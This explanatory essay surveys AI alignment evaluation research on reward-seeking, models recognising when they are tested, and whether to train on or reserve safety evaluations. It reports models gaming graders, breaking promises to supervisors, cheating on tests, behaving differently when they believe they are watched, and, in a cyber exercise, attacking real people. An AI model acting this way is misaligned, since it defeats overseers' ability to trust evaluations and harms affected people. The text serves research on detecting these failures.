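A model can pass an unfamiliar test by working out what the test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a judge, a program or a monitor. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers on both old and new scenarios, so comparing their scores can't tell them apart.

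Højmark and colleagues distinguish them by changing what the model believes:

1. They write synthetic articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

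Their measure is

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

A positive gap means the model favored the grader over the other party. The researchers used fine-tuning to give the model the beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or treat it as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the work without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

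| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would look honest in a test that it believed rewarded honesty. The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to write a for-loop. During training, the average gap in the grader's favor grew, while the gaps between other parties changed little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a copy of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

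These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because it went through safety training afterward. But they suggest that a second judge can miss overfitting to the evaluator, because a model that can infer what each judge rewards can satisfy both. More safety training may not help either, because it could simply teach the model which behavior the judge rewards in that kind of scenario.

### When the model recognizes the test

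The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that often suspects it is being tested may misbehave more in real use than it does in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and suspects a test in 96% of all test runs. If all the misbehavior happened in the other 4%, the model misbehaved in a quarter of the runs in which it suspected nothing. Its rate in real use could then be close to 25% if it rarely suspects a test there. This is the worst case, and the rate in real use could also be 1% or less.

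The 96% figure doesn't show which case applies. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. We would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion wouldn't make the test unrepresentative.

For some OpenAI models, this kind of reasoning is rare in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) covers a broader category that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. Reviewers confirmed reasoning in this broader category in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. These are different models, and the reviewers could count only what the models wrote down.

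Keeping evaluations out of training doesn't prevent models from recognizing them. During a part of o3's training that contained no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. It is also hard to tell whether later training removes this recognition or hides it. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, misbehavior fell from 95.2% late in that part of training to 0.7% in the released model, and written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had become better motivated or had stopped writing those thoughts down.

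Experiments that change what the model believes about the test are more informative than counts of its remarks about being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick and tentative study of one environment. Anthropic instead suppressed an internal signal of test recognition in a successor to Claude Opus 4.5. Ivanov quotes the model's system card (the safety report published with a model) as finding that misbehavior rose moderately, to a rate above that of Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5.

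Recognizing an evaluation can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar decisions from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This may be consistent with Fable 5.2's reaction, because the line about "agent behaviour" also hinted at the objective.

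Developers therefore need to report how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, and in which direction. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse.

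A failure can still be informative when the model thinks it is in a test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

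Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

### Fixing the fault or keeping the measure

When an evaluation finds a fault, developers can train on similar scenarios or keep the evaluation as a held-out test. The argument for training is that the fault will harm people. If the support company knows that its assistant gives out addresses, it can't reasonably release the assistant unchanged to protect a test set. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as one particular *jailbreak* (a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules). An evaluation of that jailbreak covers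 most of the problem, so developers lose little by training on it.

The argument for keeping a safety evaluation out of training is that many faults are symptoms of a broader problem. Anthropic cared about the blackmail scenario because it might reveal how the model behaves in other dilemmas, though nobody expects a deployed model to face that exact scenario. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such an evaluation risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

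So the choice depends largely on how narrow the fault is. Developers can investigate this by testing the fix on different kinds of scenarios. If the improvement carries over, they have fixed more than the symptom. Training on the advice conversations may offer some of both benefits, because it reduced the fault without showing the model any honeypots. However, the honeypot score still guided the choice of advice data.

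### What it costs to reserve evaluations

The usual compromise is to train against some evaluations and reserve others for the final test. This leaves fewer scenarios for finding and fixing faults, and each time developers change the model in response to a reserved evaluation, they need a new one. They could ask for only a pass or fail, as in the one-bit ladder, but then they wouldn't learn what the model had done wrong.

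The number of different situations is another limit. Suppose a company reserves five kinds of scenario, chosen at random from all the kinds that matter, runs each one thousands of times and sees no failures. The 95% upper limit on the share of kinds in which the model fails is still

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

With ten kinds, the limit is 26%. More runs of the same five kinds can't lower the limit, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves in those five.

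Reserved scenarios also have to stay secret to avoid contamination. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the test.

Real use provides a steady supply of new test cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes the opening of a real conversation, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that this realistic context seems to make models considerably less likely to recognize that they are being tested. But the method finds only faults common enough to appear in the sample. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, developers would have to replay about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so they still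 need invented scenarios for the rarest and most serious failures.
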